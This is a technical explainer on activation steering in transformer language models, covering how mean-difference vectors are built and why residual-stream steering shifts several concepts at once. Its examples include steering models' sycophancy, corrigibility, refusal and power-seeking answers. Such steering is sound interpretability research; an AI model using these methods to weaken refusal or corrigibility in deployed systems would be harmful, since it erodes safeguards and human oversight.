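# Why steering the residual stream moves several concepts at once, and what steering sparse features or attention queries changes

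## What steering is and where in a transformer it can be applied

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes some of these numbers while the model runs, leaving its weights and the prompt the same. Usually an engineer adds one fixed vector at one point in the network, which shifts the output towards a concept or behaviour, such as truthfulness or refusal. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told Meta's Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its view. When they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet and pointed to the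 sugar, calories and fat.

Changing one concept in a model's output can also change others. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the same messages with and without an instruction to be concise, and asked a judge model which answer sounded more expert. The concise answer won 25.6% of the comparisons. They found the same conflict with steering when they kept the concise prompt on Llama 3 8B and added a vector for expertise. Against a neutral answer, the model's win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 66%, while its win rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 37%.

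A steering vector alone can also cause this kind of side effect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that steering Google's Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness also made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When an intervention changes concepts or behaviours other than its target, this is called entanglement. How far the change spreads depends partly on where in the network the vector is added.

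### One token through one layer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. Each layer receives token $i$ as a vector $h_i$ of $d$ numbers, called the token's residual stream. The length $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The residual stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

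The layer first makes a rescaled copy of the vector, by an operation called layer normalisation:

$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i)$$

This copy is the attention input. The original $h_i$ stays in the stream. The layer contains many attention heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies $z_i$ by three matrices that it learned in training:

$$Q_i = z_i W_Q, \qquad K_i = z_i W_K, \qquad V_i = z_i W_V$$

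These are the token's query, key and value for that head. (Capitals keep the small $v$ free for the steering vector.) They are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers; call that length $d'$. The head then compares token $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, since the model cannot look ahead, and turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{Q_i \cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d'}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

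The second step is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} V_j$$

A further matrix $W_O$ for each head brings this short vector back to length $d$, and the layer adds the results of all heads to the stream. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles each token separately, works on a normalised copy of the new sum and adds its own result:

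$$g_i = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_i W_O, \qquad h_i' = g_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(g_i))$$

The vector $h_i'$ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

In an attention head, the match between query and keys determines how much the head attends to each token, and the values separately determine what it copies from those tokens. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head working at "it" might have a query that fits the key of "cat" much better than that of "slept". If the two scores are 2 and 0 and we ignore the other tokens, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the value of "cat". Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 7 and 5 would give the same weights. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, uses this division to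 split a head's response to an injected vector into a query-key part and a value-output part.

The formulas leave out two details of current models. Many models rotate queries and keys according to the token's position, and many let several heads share one set of keys and values. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) uses similar notation, also omits the rotation, and says that including it requires only minor changes.

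### The steering vector and how to compute it

A steering vector $v$ is a direction in the space of activations. In the commonest form of steering, the model runs normally up to a chosen layer, and there the update is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha v$$

The steering strength is $\alpha$. A positive $\alpha$ promotes the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Ong and colleagues apply the update at every token of the prompt and the answer, whereas Panickssery and colleagues apply it only after the user's prompt. Some papers, such as *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), first scale $v$ to length one so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the change, while others keep the original length of $v$. Steering strengths from different papers are therefore not comparable.

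The standard recipe for $v$ needs no training. Collect a set $D^+$ of texts that show the concept and a set $D^-$ of texts that do not. Run the model on each text $x$ and record the activation $h(x)$ at the chosen layer, normally at the last token, because only that token has the whole text in view. Then subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

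This is the mean-difference vector, and it can be computed the same way for queries, values or any other activation. A direction can also come from principal components or the weights of a trained classifier, but Torop and colleagues cite several comparisons in which the difference of means did better.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, applies this recipe to tightly matched examples. In one of their questions, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and is asked whether it consents, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by the people in charge, the positive text is the question followed by "A" and the negative text is the same question followed by "B". The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter in both texts, take the difference and average it over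 the whole dataset. Because the two texts are otherwise identical, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The effect of the letter itself also cancels out, provided that the behaviour's answer is "A" about as often as "B". Any difference that is consistent across the dataset stays in the vector, whether or not the researchers want it there.

How well this works varies by behaviour. On held-out questions, Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added at strength 1 and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the corresponding probabilities were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not increase sycophancy in that format, although steering visibly changed it in the dessert answer. Human readers and GPT-4 both judged the generated text to be worse at larger strengths, so the researchers capped the range.

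CAA was an early steering method, but the methods before it took more computation or gave noisier vectors. Work from 2020 to 2022 used a separate classifier to push activations, or searched for each vector by gradient descent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that one pair of prompts could be enough. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the residual stream, after which the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector from one pair is noisy, so for CAA Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Also in 2023, Li and colleagues steered the outputs of selected attention heads towards truthfulness, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues used differences in mean activations to study refusal.

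### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector is a sensible way to change a concept only if the concept corresponds to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Earlier work found that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which supports this hypothesis. A model can hold many more directions than its stream has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

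*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are. The survey therefore recommends stating the claim for one model, one location in the network, one feature and one dataset. Changing only the feature can reverse the result. When researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello, the classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the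 current player's pieces from the opponent's.

Two other points in the survey matter more for steering than the counterexamples. First, a classifier that finds a concept in the activations shows that the information is there, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it. Second, the mathematical results that tie concepts to directions, such that moving along one leaves unrelated concepts unchanged, hold only for the last layer, while experiments mostly find steering strongest in the middle layers. So showing that a mean-difference vector changes its target concept doesn't establish that it leaves other concepts unchanged.

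Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that there is no agreed explanation of why steering works. They propose that examples in the prompt act as evidence for a concept, that steering changes the concept's prior odds, and that the two effects add up on a logarithmic scale. The predictions of a model fitted this way had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's held-out answer probabilities on five persona datasets. Under this account, a small increase in the steering strength $\alpha$ can produce a sudden, large shift in behaviour near a tipping point.

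### The possible sites

Steering can also be applied outside the residual stream. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) contrast two extremes: changing the stream, which alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at the same time, and changing a query, which adds a single term to one head's attention scores. The table lists the main sites for a vector added at every token.

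| Intervention site | What a change there can reach |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer ($h_i'$) | Every head and MLP in all later layers, and the output scores directly |
| Attention input ($z_i$) | The queries, keys and values of all heads in that layer; everything later only through what those heads write to the stream |
| Query ($Q_i$) | One head's attention weights, and so the mix of values it copies |
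| Key ($K_j$) | Nothing: all scores for a given query shift equally, and the softmax cancels the shift |
| Value ($V_j$) | One head's output, with its attention weights unchanged; then the stream |
| Head output ($o_i$) | The stream, through that head's output matrix; then the layer's MLP and all later layers |
| MLP output | The stream at the end of the layer; then all later layers and the output scores |
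| Feature of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary) | Whatever the rewritten activation can reach; for the residual stream, everything in the top row |

Some of these rows describe the same arithmetic. Attention weights sum to one, so adding $\alpha v$ to every value in a head changes the head's output by exactly $\alpha v$. In the standard layout, adding $\alpha v$ to an MLP's output is also the same as adding it to the stream after that layer. In practice, these methods differ in which activations are used to estimate $v$, and this can have a large effect. Torop and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking answers, which a judge model scored from 1 to 4. The unsteered model averaged 1.83. Vectors estimated from MLP outputs raised the average to 2.15, and vectors estimated from layer outputs raised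 it to 2.49. Part of the gap may be due to the separate searches for each method's best layers and strength.

The table lists the computations that a change can reach, but fewer of them may carry its effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces how refusal vectors added to the residual stream act on three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). Nearly all of the most important connections ran into attention values, MLPs and the output layer, rather than queries or keys. At least for refusal, a vector added to the stream seems to work mainly by changing what attention heads copy, with little effect on which tokens they attend to.

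## Why adding one vector to the residual stream moves several concepts

A vector added to the residual stream can reach every later attention head and MLP, but it could do so and still change only its target concept. Side effects on other concepts have four causes, any of which can occur without the others: concept directions overlap, the examples used to compute the vector differ in more than the concept, normalisation shrinks everything the vector does not contain, and later layers turn one direction into others.

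Papers on steering describe three kinds of entanglement. In the first, two concept directions are not at right angles. In the second, which Ong and colleagues measure, steering one behaviour changes another in the model's answers, whatever the angle between their vectors. In the third, one setting changes two quantities at once. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use the word this way for the steering strength, which changes both the direction and the length of the state. A result about one kind does not carry over to another. For example, a small angle between two vectors does not show that the behaviours are coupled.

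### Overlapping directions

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be vectors of length one for two concepts, and let a concept's readout be the dot product of the state $h$ with its vector. Steering along $u_1$ changes the second readout by

$$(h + \alpha u_1)\cdot u_2 - h \cdot u_2 = \alpha\,(u_1 \cdot u_2) = \alpha \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If the cosine is 0.4 and the strength is 5, the first readout rises by 5 and the second by 2.

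When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of the features' directions must overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread like the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so activating one feature changes the readouts of the other four, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference.

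Interference does little harm in the toy network because sparse features rarely occur together and because the nonlinearity filters out small errors. But steering adds the concept's vector at every token, often more strongly than ordinary text would, so occasional interference becomes constant. It is unclear how far the toy results apply to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

Chance overlap in a large model is much smaller than in a pentagon. Take a random unit vector and rotate the axes until it points along the first one. Its dot product with another random unit vector $w$ is then simply the first coordinate of $w$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ sum to one, so each averages $1/d$, and the typical overlap is

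$$|\cos\theta| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 0.088 in a query of 128 dimensions. At strength 5 in the stream, a concept with a random direction therefore moves by about 0.08, while a concept whose cosine with the steering vector is 0.4 moves by 2. The closest of a million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08. Many small overlaps also can't easily add up to a large change in one behaviour. If the behaviour depends on a weighted sum of feature readouts, that sum is itself a readout along a single direction, so the same estimate applies.

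Chance overlap alone therefore doesn't explain large side effects, and a control experiment by Ong and colleagues supports this. Steering with random vectors changed the judged behaviour scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The median statistically significant side effect of their real steering vectors was about thirty times larger.

Real concept directions overlap more than chance would predict. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each axis was the average of ten differences between antonyms. If the axes had all been at right angles, three principal components would have accounted for about 9% of their variance. They accounted for over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one.

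These overlaps affected steering. The researchers asked the models whether they associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or with "hard". They then added the vector for a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to that word's tokens only. Across pairs of axes, the shift in the answer was proportional to the cosine between the two axes. The shifts were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects of steering.

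The overlaps also resemble human associations. In a survey of 1,750 Americans, the pairs of scales on which people's ratings correlated were largely those whose axes had a high cosine similarity in the models. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that overlap lets models share information between related concepts and isn't only a result of limited space. If they are right, a wider residual stream would reduce chance overlap but not the overlap between related concepts.

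Related concepts also cluster, so the side effects of a vector depend on where it points. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change in the readouts of all non-target features $f$, when steering changes the state by $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot\delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[f f^\top\big]$$

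If the features point evenly in all directions, every $\delta$ of the same length does the same damage. For a length of 5 in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared change in the readouts is $25/4096$, or about 0.006. If a fifth of the features instead have a cosine of 0.4 with the steering vector, each of those readouts moves by 2, and the average squared change rises to about 0.8, which is about 130 times as large. On Qwen2.5-14B, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as their measure of collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

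### Confounded examples

A steering vector can move a second concept even if the two directions are exactly at right angles, because the vector may contain both. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, write the difference between two activations as a weighted sum of concept directions. Applied to a mean-difference vector, this gives

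$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar c_k^{\,+} - \bar c_k^{\,-}\right) a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the direction of concept $k$, and $\bar c_k^{\,+}$ and $\bar c_k^{\,-}$ are the average amounts of that concept in the two sets of examples. Every concept whose average differs between the sets is in the vector. Suppose an engineer wants a vector for expertise, and the expert answers contain one unit more expertise than the others but are also longer, by half a unit along a length direction. The vector is then $a_{\text{expert}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{length}}$. Scaled to length one and added with strength 5, it adds 4.5 units of expertise and 2.2 units of length.

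Collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove a confound. Differences cancel in the average when they point in opposite directions, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, but a confound points the same way in most pairs. Matched pairs like those of CAA remove it only if the other concepts have about the same value in both texts, which *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) assumes for true and false answers to the same question. Real pairs seldom meet this condition. For example, true answers may also be more hedged than false ones, in which case the truth vector also contains hedging.

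Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built two equally large sets of examples for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group of topics. They computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from that concept's own average. The vectors from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, so each unit of steering moved the state 0.85 units along that direction and at most 0.53 units along any direction at right angles to it.

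The steering score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Deleting the topic component from the vectors brought the score back to 0.58, so that component caused the loss. The skew was far stronger than a careful engineer would allow, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm ordinary confounds do.

In the worst case, the vector captures a confound instead of the target concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or contradicts it. To get a vector for correct reasoning, one might subtract the average activation on failures from the average on successes. But if nearly all the failures are on contradictions, the vector is roughly the average for entailment minus the average for contradiction.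 Adding it can push the model towards answering "entailment" regardless of what the sentences mean. Using the first principal component instead of the difference of means failed in the same way.

Confounds also complicate the evidence that concept vectors overlap. Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes are mean differences, so if the ten "beautiful" words are also more pleasant than the ten "ugly" ones, the axis partly reflects pleasantness, and its cosine with good–bad rises. A high cosine can come from the model or from the word lists, and the cosine alone does not show which.

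### Normalisation

For the normalisation before each attention block and each MLP, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, as *Angular Steering* (2025) notes. Apart from a learned factor for each coordinate, RMSNorm computes

$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which gives every state the same length. A larger share for one component therefore means a smaller share for the rest. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the state and as long as the state itself. Their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the original, so normalisation leaves every original component at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, of its previous size. More generally, if the added vector is $r$ times as long as the state, the original components shrink by the factor $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$:

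| Length of the added vector, relative to the state | Length of the state after steering | Cosine of the state with the steering vector | Size of all other components after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Increasing the steering strength has diminishing returns. Raising the steering vector's relative length from 1 to 2 strengthens the target component by about a quarter but weakens everything else by more than a third. This includes the user's instructions and the facts in the prompt, even if they don't overlap with the steering vector.

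Attention magnifies the loss because each attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, and both shrink. If steering shrinks the original components of every token to 0.71 of their size, the part of each score that comes from the original states falls by half. In the earlier example, the token "it" had a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "slept". Those scores would become 1 and 0, and the weight on "cat" would drop from 0.88 to 0.73, before counting anything the steering vector itself adds to the scores.

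Normalisation can also weaken the steering vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that trained vectors worked less well at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B than at neighbouring layers. To find out why, the researchers trained vectors at successive points between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25. Steering recovered once they added the vector after layer 25's input normalisation, so that step had been limiting its effect.

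The table also shows that a single strength setting changes both the angle and the length of the state. Reaching a cosine of 0.71 with the concept makes the state 41% longer, unless the method sets the angle and the length separately. Aparin and Gaintseva did this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear classifiers identified concepts about as well from states rescaled to length one as from the original states, and hardly better than chance from the length alone, so the information is in the direction for the concepts they tested.

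The length of the state still affected the quality of the text. The researchers turned the states until their cosine with the concept was 0.7, almost exactly as in the third row of the table, and compared several lengths. Keeping the original length could greatly increase perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Making the state 20% longer, the largest increase they tried, gave the lowest perplexity in every split of the data. It reduced perplexity by up to 1.8-fold and changed the steering effect little.

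The next normalisation removes the extra length from its output, but the residual stream keeps it, and this length determines how much the outputs of later layers count relative to the steered state. Aparin and Gaintseva instead hypothesise that a longer state leaves more capacity for information besides the concept.

### Later computation

Later layers compute with the steered state, and what they write back need not lie along the steering vector. A single MLP neuron is enough to show this. Suppose it reads how medical and how urgent a request is, and writes the result along a direction for caution:

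$$\text{caution added} = \max(0,\; x_{\text{medical}} + x_{\text{urgent}} - 3)$$

Suppose all three directions are at right angles to each other. A request with one unit of each direction the neuron reads gives a sum of 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the neuron adds nothing. Steering with 5 units of "medical" raises the sum to 7, and the neuron adds 4 units of caution. Steering with one unit only brings the sum to the threshold, so the neuron still adds no caution. The side effect depends on the steering strength and the text, so the angle between the "medical" and caution directions is not enough to predict it.

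The neuron also works only one way. It converts "medical" into caution, but steering towards caution leaves "medical" unchanged unless some other component does the reverse. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot explain the asymmetric side effects that Ong and colleagues found. Making two steering vectors orthogonal also does not guarantee that the behaviours are independent, because a neuron can still convert one concept into the other.

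A full model has thousands of such neurons in each layer. The steering vector also enters the queries, keys and values of every attention head in the next layer. Those heads write their changed outputs to the stream, and the following layers read both these outputs and the original vector. For refusal, most of the effect seems to pass through values and MLPs, as the previous section described.

Ong and colleagues tested how much a few layers of this computation matter. On ordinary, unsteered text, they fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the state at one layer from the state four to five layers earlier. They also trained a probe $r_j$ at the later layer to recognise each behaviour $j$. Their forecast for the effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

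$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Without $W$, the forecast uses overlap alone. For steering vectors whose side effects the researchers held out, including $W$ raised the average rank correlation between forecast and measured effects from 0.29 to 0.35 on Gemma-3-4B, from 0.34 to 0.39 on Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.25 to 0.35 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The gain shows that later computation matters, but these correlations are far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that the researchers found between two measurements of the side effects. They attribute most of the remaining error to the probes, because replacing the map with the real change in activations helped only a little. The forecast also stops at the later layer, which is layer 20 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, so it omits fourteen layers of computation.

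Later computation may also explain why cosine similarity predicted side effects well for Kozlowski and Boutyline but poorly for Ong and colleagues, who found that the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the tokens of one word and recorded which of two antonyms the model chose as the next token. Ong and colleagues steered every token and had a judge score whole answers on 67 behaviours. A change has many more opportunities to spread when the model writes a whole answer, because each new token also depends on the ones already written.

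### When one concept can move alone

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work out when adding a vector moves one concept and leaves others alone. They consider only the model's last step, where the final state $\lambda(x)$ for a text $x$ meets an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

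Adding $c\,\bar\lambda$ to the final state changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by

$$c\;\bar\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

and the log odds of "King" against "king" by the corresponding product. A vector therefore changes gender without changing capitalisation if the first product is positive and the second is zero.

To state this generally, Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word that becomes French cannot also become Russian. Let $\bar\gamma_W$ be the common direction of the output differences for concept $W$, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man". A steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$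 moves $W$ alone if

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$.

The condition compares a steering vector with output differences. The angle between two steering vectors plays no part in it, and a model with two dimensions shows why that angle can mislead. Let the output differences for gender and capitalisation be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the steering vectors be the same. Each steering vector moves only its own concept. Now multiply every output vector by $A$ and every final state by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse, where

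$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$ and all the probabilities stay the same. But the output differences are now $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with a cosine of 0.71, and the steering vectors are $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, with a cosine of −0.71. Each steering vector still moves only its own concept. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions, and you can't tell from the ordinary cosine whether two concepts are independent. In earlier layers, ordinary length matters because normalisation divides by it, but a right angle still doesn't prove independence.

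Park and colleagues therefore look for a different inner product, that is, a different rule for measuring lengths and angles. They call an inner product causal if it puts every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles. With enough separable concepts, it also converts the output direction of each concept into its steering vector. The version they use is

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma', \qquad \bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W$$

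where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the example, suppose that the first version of the model has the identity matrix as its covariance. The second then has

$$AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying its inverse by the gender difference $(1,0)$ gives $(1,-1)$, the correct steering vector.

This formula assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are $d$ concepts, all causally separable from one another, whose directions span the whole space. It also assumes that the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. They can still be correlated in running text, where, for instance, French sentences might be about men more often than English ones. Even under these assumptions, $d$ numbers in the inner product remain free, and Park and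 colleagues set them all to one without claiming a reason for that choice.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most pairs of concept vectors were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts. Capitalisation, for example, overlapped with several language pairs, possibly because German capitalises all its nouns. Steering also worked as predicted. After "Long live the", adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

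However, near-right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same inner product to made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and found the same right angles. It also found them between joy and sadness, which we would expect to be opposites, and even after replacing the trained output vectors with random numbers. Multiplying by the inverse covariance spreads the word vectors out as evenly as possible, and random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. A product near zero is useful for steering whatever its cause, because it keeps the other log odds nearly constant, but it also means that adding a joy vector at right angles to sadness would not reduce sadness.

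*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the inner product to 28 contrasts between European languages in three newer models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly at right angles. The remaining overlaps depended on how similar the languages were, a pattern chance would not produce. Adding the vectors shifted the log odds of single words but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

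This gap between words and text is consistent with the theory applying only to the final state, because no normalisation, attention head or MLP comes after that state to spread the change within a single prediction. The theory also needs pairs of single words that differ in one concept, and no such pair exists for sycophancy or, as Lee and colleagues point out, for a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

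Superposition also limits how well concepts can be separated, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, under any inner product. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts that vary independently, the signs of three coordinates, in a space of two dimensions, where at least two of the three directions must overlap. Likewise, a model with 4,097 independent concepts in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions cannot give each one a direction at right angles to all the others.

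## How large the side effects of residual steering are

Ong and colleagues made the broadest measurement of how often residual steering produces side effects and how large they are. They steered three open models towards each of 67 behaviours and scored the answers on all 67.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

The behaviours include empathy, humour, the use of analogies, secure coding and caution with numbers. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to the residual stream at one middle layer. Many behaviours appear only when the prompt suits them. For example, a model has little reason to show empathy when answering a coding question. So they used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests that border on harmful.

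They steered with each vector at five strengths and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength. With 67 vectors and 96 prompts, that makes about 128,000 answers per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

These scores go into what the researchers call a cross-effect matrix, with one row for each steered behaviour $i$ and one column for each measured behaviour $j$. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line through the 20 scores $s_{jp}$ and took its slope:

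$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p}\hat\beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength, the matrix entry $M_{ij}$ is the average slope over all prompts, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths for vector $i$. Suppose the average scores for initiative are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 at strengths −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope is 10 and the range is 0.04 wide, so $\Delta$ is 0.4, which means initiative rises by 0.4 points from one end of the range to the other.

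The researchers dropped the rows for vectors that did not reliably change even their own behaviour, but kept those behaviours as columns. They counted a side effect as significant if the average slope was large compared with its variation across prompts, after a correction that limits false positives to about 5% of the significant results.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
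| Steering vectors that changed their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of significant side effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, a vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, but the number varied widely. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. The largest side effect on that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. The typical side effect was much smaller, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, or 7–8% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores.

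The experiment could not reliably detect changes below about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so more pairs may have small side effects. The random vectors mentioned earlier hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the detected effects are not just from disturbing the model. That control covered only one random seed and six matrix entries, but it used 7.5 times the normal strength.

Much of the matrix follows one pattern. Suppose that vector $i$ makes answers more elaborate by an amount $a_i$, and that behaviour $j$ increases by $b_j$ for each unit of elaboration. Every entry would then be a product:

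$$M_{ij} \approx a_i b_j$$

The best fit of this form explains about 64% of the variance in each of the three models. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise or fall together, and minimal answers and punchy advertising copy move in the opposite direction. An engineer who steers one of these models should therefore first check whether its answers have become more elaborate or more terse.

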